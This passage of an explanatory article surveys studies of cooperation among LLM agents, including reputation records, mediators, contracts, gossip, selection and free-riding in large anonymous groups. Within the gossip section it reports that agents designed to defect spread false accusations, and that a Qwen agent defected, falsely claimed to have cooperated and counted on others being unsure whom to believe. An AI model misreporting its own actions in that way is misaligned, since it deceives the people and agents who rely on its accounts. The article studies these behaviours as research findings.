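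Cooperation with a short record also fell as the game became more likely to continue, from 54 percent at δ = 0.7 to 41 percent at 0.8 and 32 percent at 0.9, even though a higher δ should make a good reputation more valuable. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which gives later rounds more weight when δ is higher. If cooperation declines during a game, a higher δ lowers the score even when the models behave the same way. With a fixed partner, cooperation stayed between 77 and 86 percent whatever the settings.

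In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account of the project, Tewolde suggests that current models struggle to turn histories into decisions. They have to work out what a record shows about a partner and then how to respond, and they had no way to agree on a shared norm for judging one another. A system that published verdicts instead of histories might do better.

### How mediators and contracts work

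Mediators and contracts change the current game, so agents need not rely on anyone remembering it later. Both produced more cooperation than repeated play with a fixed partner did, even though the agents using them played only once.

A mediator plays for any agent that delegates its move. The mediator's rule is public and depends only on how many agents delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule could be to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. If both delegate, each earns 2 points. An agent that plays for itself while its partner delegates earns at most 1, because the mediator defects against it. An agent that delegates can't be exploited, because the mediator cooperates only when both agents delegate.

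A contract attaches a payment to each move and takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose that anyone who defects has to pay the other player 2 points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Player defects | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Cooperating now earns more whatever the partner does, so a player who has signed need not predict its partner's move at all.

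In the experiment, every model proposed a mediator or contract, all the players voted, and one of the most popular proposals took effect. A single good proposal was often enough. Cooperating was at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did, under 94 percent of the contracts proposed in the public goods game and 81 percent of those proposed in the prisoner's dilemma. Weaker models still had trouble. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators, partly because it often failed to delegate even to a well-designed one.

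Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly, because they move points between players. Gemini without written reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

These remedies should also work against whitewashers, since defectors face the consequences before they can change their names. But unlike tit-for-tat, the remedies need an institution. A mediator must be able to act for the agents and keep to its published rule, and a contract requires somebody who can verify moves and collect payments.

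### What happens when successful models spread

In a market, users may switch to whichever models earn the most, which could drive out cooperative ones. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that started with equal shares of the six models and let models with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. In single games, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With a fixed partner, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts it rose to very close to 1.

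So competition need not destroy cooperation, and in this simulation it favoured models that cooperated well with each other. But the simulation changed how common each model was without changing how any of them behaved. The score of 0.99 is therefore for the final population, not the original mix of six models.

Tewolde and colleagues could not run this test with changing partners. The simulation requires a table of what each model earns against every other model. No such table exists when partners change, because a model's earnings from one partner also depend on how the rest of the population has treated both of them. It is therefore unknown whether selection would have raised the scores of 0.32 and 0.23.

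*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) combined selection with changing partners in a donation game. Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose what share of its resources to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. The pairings ruled out direct reciprocity, and the agents did not know how long the game would last. The six agents with the most resources at the end stayed for the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The researchers did five runs of ten generations for each model.

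Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. In the best run for each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Claude and 1.23 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65 percent for GPT-4o. Claude developed cooperation in only three of its five runs. First-generation agents donated an average of 50 to 54 percent of their resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial donations have to exceed some threshold for cooperation to develop, which would make the outcome depend heavily on a few early strategies.

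Claude's donations may have risen because Claude tends to make advice more generous each time it rewrites it, rather than because of selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Such a tendency would raise donations even if survival did not depend on success. The experiment could not separate the two explanations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting by adding a condition without selection.

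More information about past donations helped cooperation grow in the donation game. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

The amount of information may explain why CoopEval's fuller record did not have the same effect. The donation game's record is a single chain of at most three donations, which is about the minimum needed to recognise a justified refusal. CoopEval's record branches because it also includes each past opponent's own history. By the fourth round of a two-player game, the prompt can list seven games for each player, many of them between agents the model has never met.

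Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. With this option, Claude's agents ended up richer on average, although they used it in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14 percent and became much poorer.

### When agents publish what they think of each other

A public message can include a judgement as well as a fact, so that readers do not have to interpret a partner's history themselves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of gossip with nine agents in a donation game where a donor who helped gave up 1 point and the recipient gained 5. Every agent was a donor four times, and each of the 36 possible pairs met only once, so nobody could repay a partner directly. Only the two players saw the donor's move. The recipient then published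 a message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

The table shows how often donors helped. In the last two columns, helping is not an equilibrium, either because the agents know which round is the last or because δ is below the cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2.

| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
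| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini behaved much as the theory of indirect reciprocity predicts, helping only when the benefit of a good reputation outweighed what they gave up to earn it. GPT-4o mini helped almost every time once there was gossip, even when it had nothing to gain, so its cooperation is little evidence of whether gossip deters defection. Other studies have found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Zhu and colleagues argue that these models are more sensitive to incentives, which can make them more or less cooperative.

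These results are much better than CoopEval's for several likely reasons. The benefit of helping was five times the cost, compared with twice in CoopEval. By the calculation above, helping is therefore worthwhile if it raises the next donor's chance of helping by about 20 percentage points, rather than 62.5. All nine agents were also copies of one model and probably judged conduct in similar ways, whereas CoopEval mixed different models. The prompt also described each agent as far-sighted and rational, and warned donors that the recipient's message would stay on a permanent public log.

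Cooperation also depended on the setting. When both players chose at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate with gossip was only 17 percent for Llama, 23 percent for Gemini and 49 percent for Qwen. DeepSeek with reasoning still cooperated every time.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1, to test whether the judgements themselves mattered. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. When the researchers told them that 1 was good and 0 was bad, some models still did worse than they had with full messages. This supports the idea that agents need a shared way of judging a record as well as access to it.

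Gossip also lets agents lie. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two because they checked the messages against their own experience and stopped helping the defectors.

Gossip worked less well when donors could publish their own accounts of what they had done. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini still helped at least 94 percent of the time, but Qwen fell from 69 percent to zero, Llama from 94 to 15 and Kimi from 73 to 22. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models, but for these three it had lost most or all of its effect. In one example, a Qwen agent defected, reported that it had cooperated, and reasoned that others would be unsure whom to believe. The defectors in these tests kept the same names, so the study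 does not show how well gossip works against whitewashing.

### Hundreds of agents that cannot identify each other

Records and gossip don't help if agents cannot tell who did what. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can use the service heavily or hold back, and if too many use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. The assistants notice the slowdown but don't know who caused it.

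In the experiments, groups of 4 to 256 players played three games for 20 rounds each. Each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The first game was a public goods game, the second required half the group to contribute to prevent a disaster, and in the third, players harvested a shared resource that could run out.

Willis and colleagues had models write the agents' strategies in advance, because asking a model for every move would have been expensive. The two-player experiment in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which Zúñiga Bolívar later repeated, used the same method. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each game, 9,216 in all. The prompts used words such as "altruistic" for the collective strategies and "opportunistic" for the selfish ones.

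Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two attitudes. After each set of games, each user compared payoffs with another user picked at random and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. In larger groups, the selfish attitude came to dominate and overall payoffs ended up low.

The public goods game shows why group size matters. Each contributor gives up 1 point, and the group shares 2 points equally. In any round, a free-rider earns 1 point more than a contributor in the same group. Contributors can earn more than free-riders on average only if they happen to be in groups with more contributors. In a group of four, each contribution gives every member half a point, so being grouped with more contributors can make up for part of the point given up. In a group of 64, each contribution gives every member about 0.03 points,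 and a user who looks for the highest-scoring choice will nearly always find that it is free-riding.

Tit-for-tat can't correct this because players who see only the number of cooperators, like other anonymous strangers, can't retaliate against a defector without also harming everyone else.

Selection favors cooperation in CoopEval but free-riding in these large groups, and the two results are compatible. With a fixed partner, a model that cooperates with others like it can withhold cooperation from a defector, so it earns more and spreads. In a large anonymous group, free-riders share fully in what the contributors produce, so copying the most successful users makes free-riding more common.
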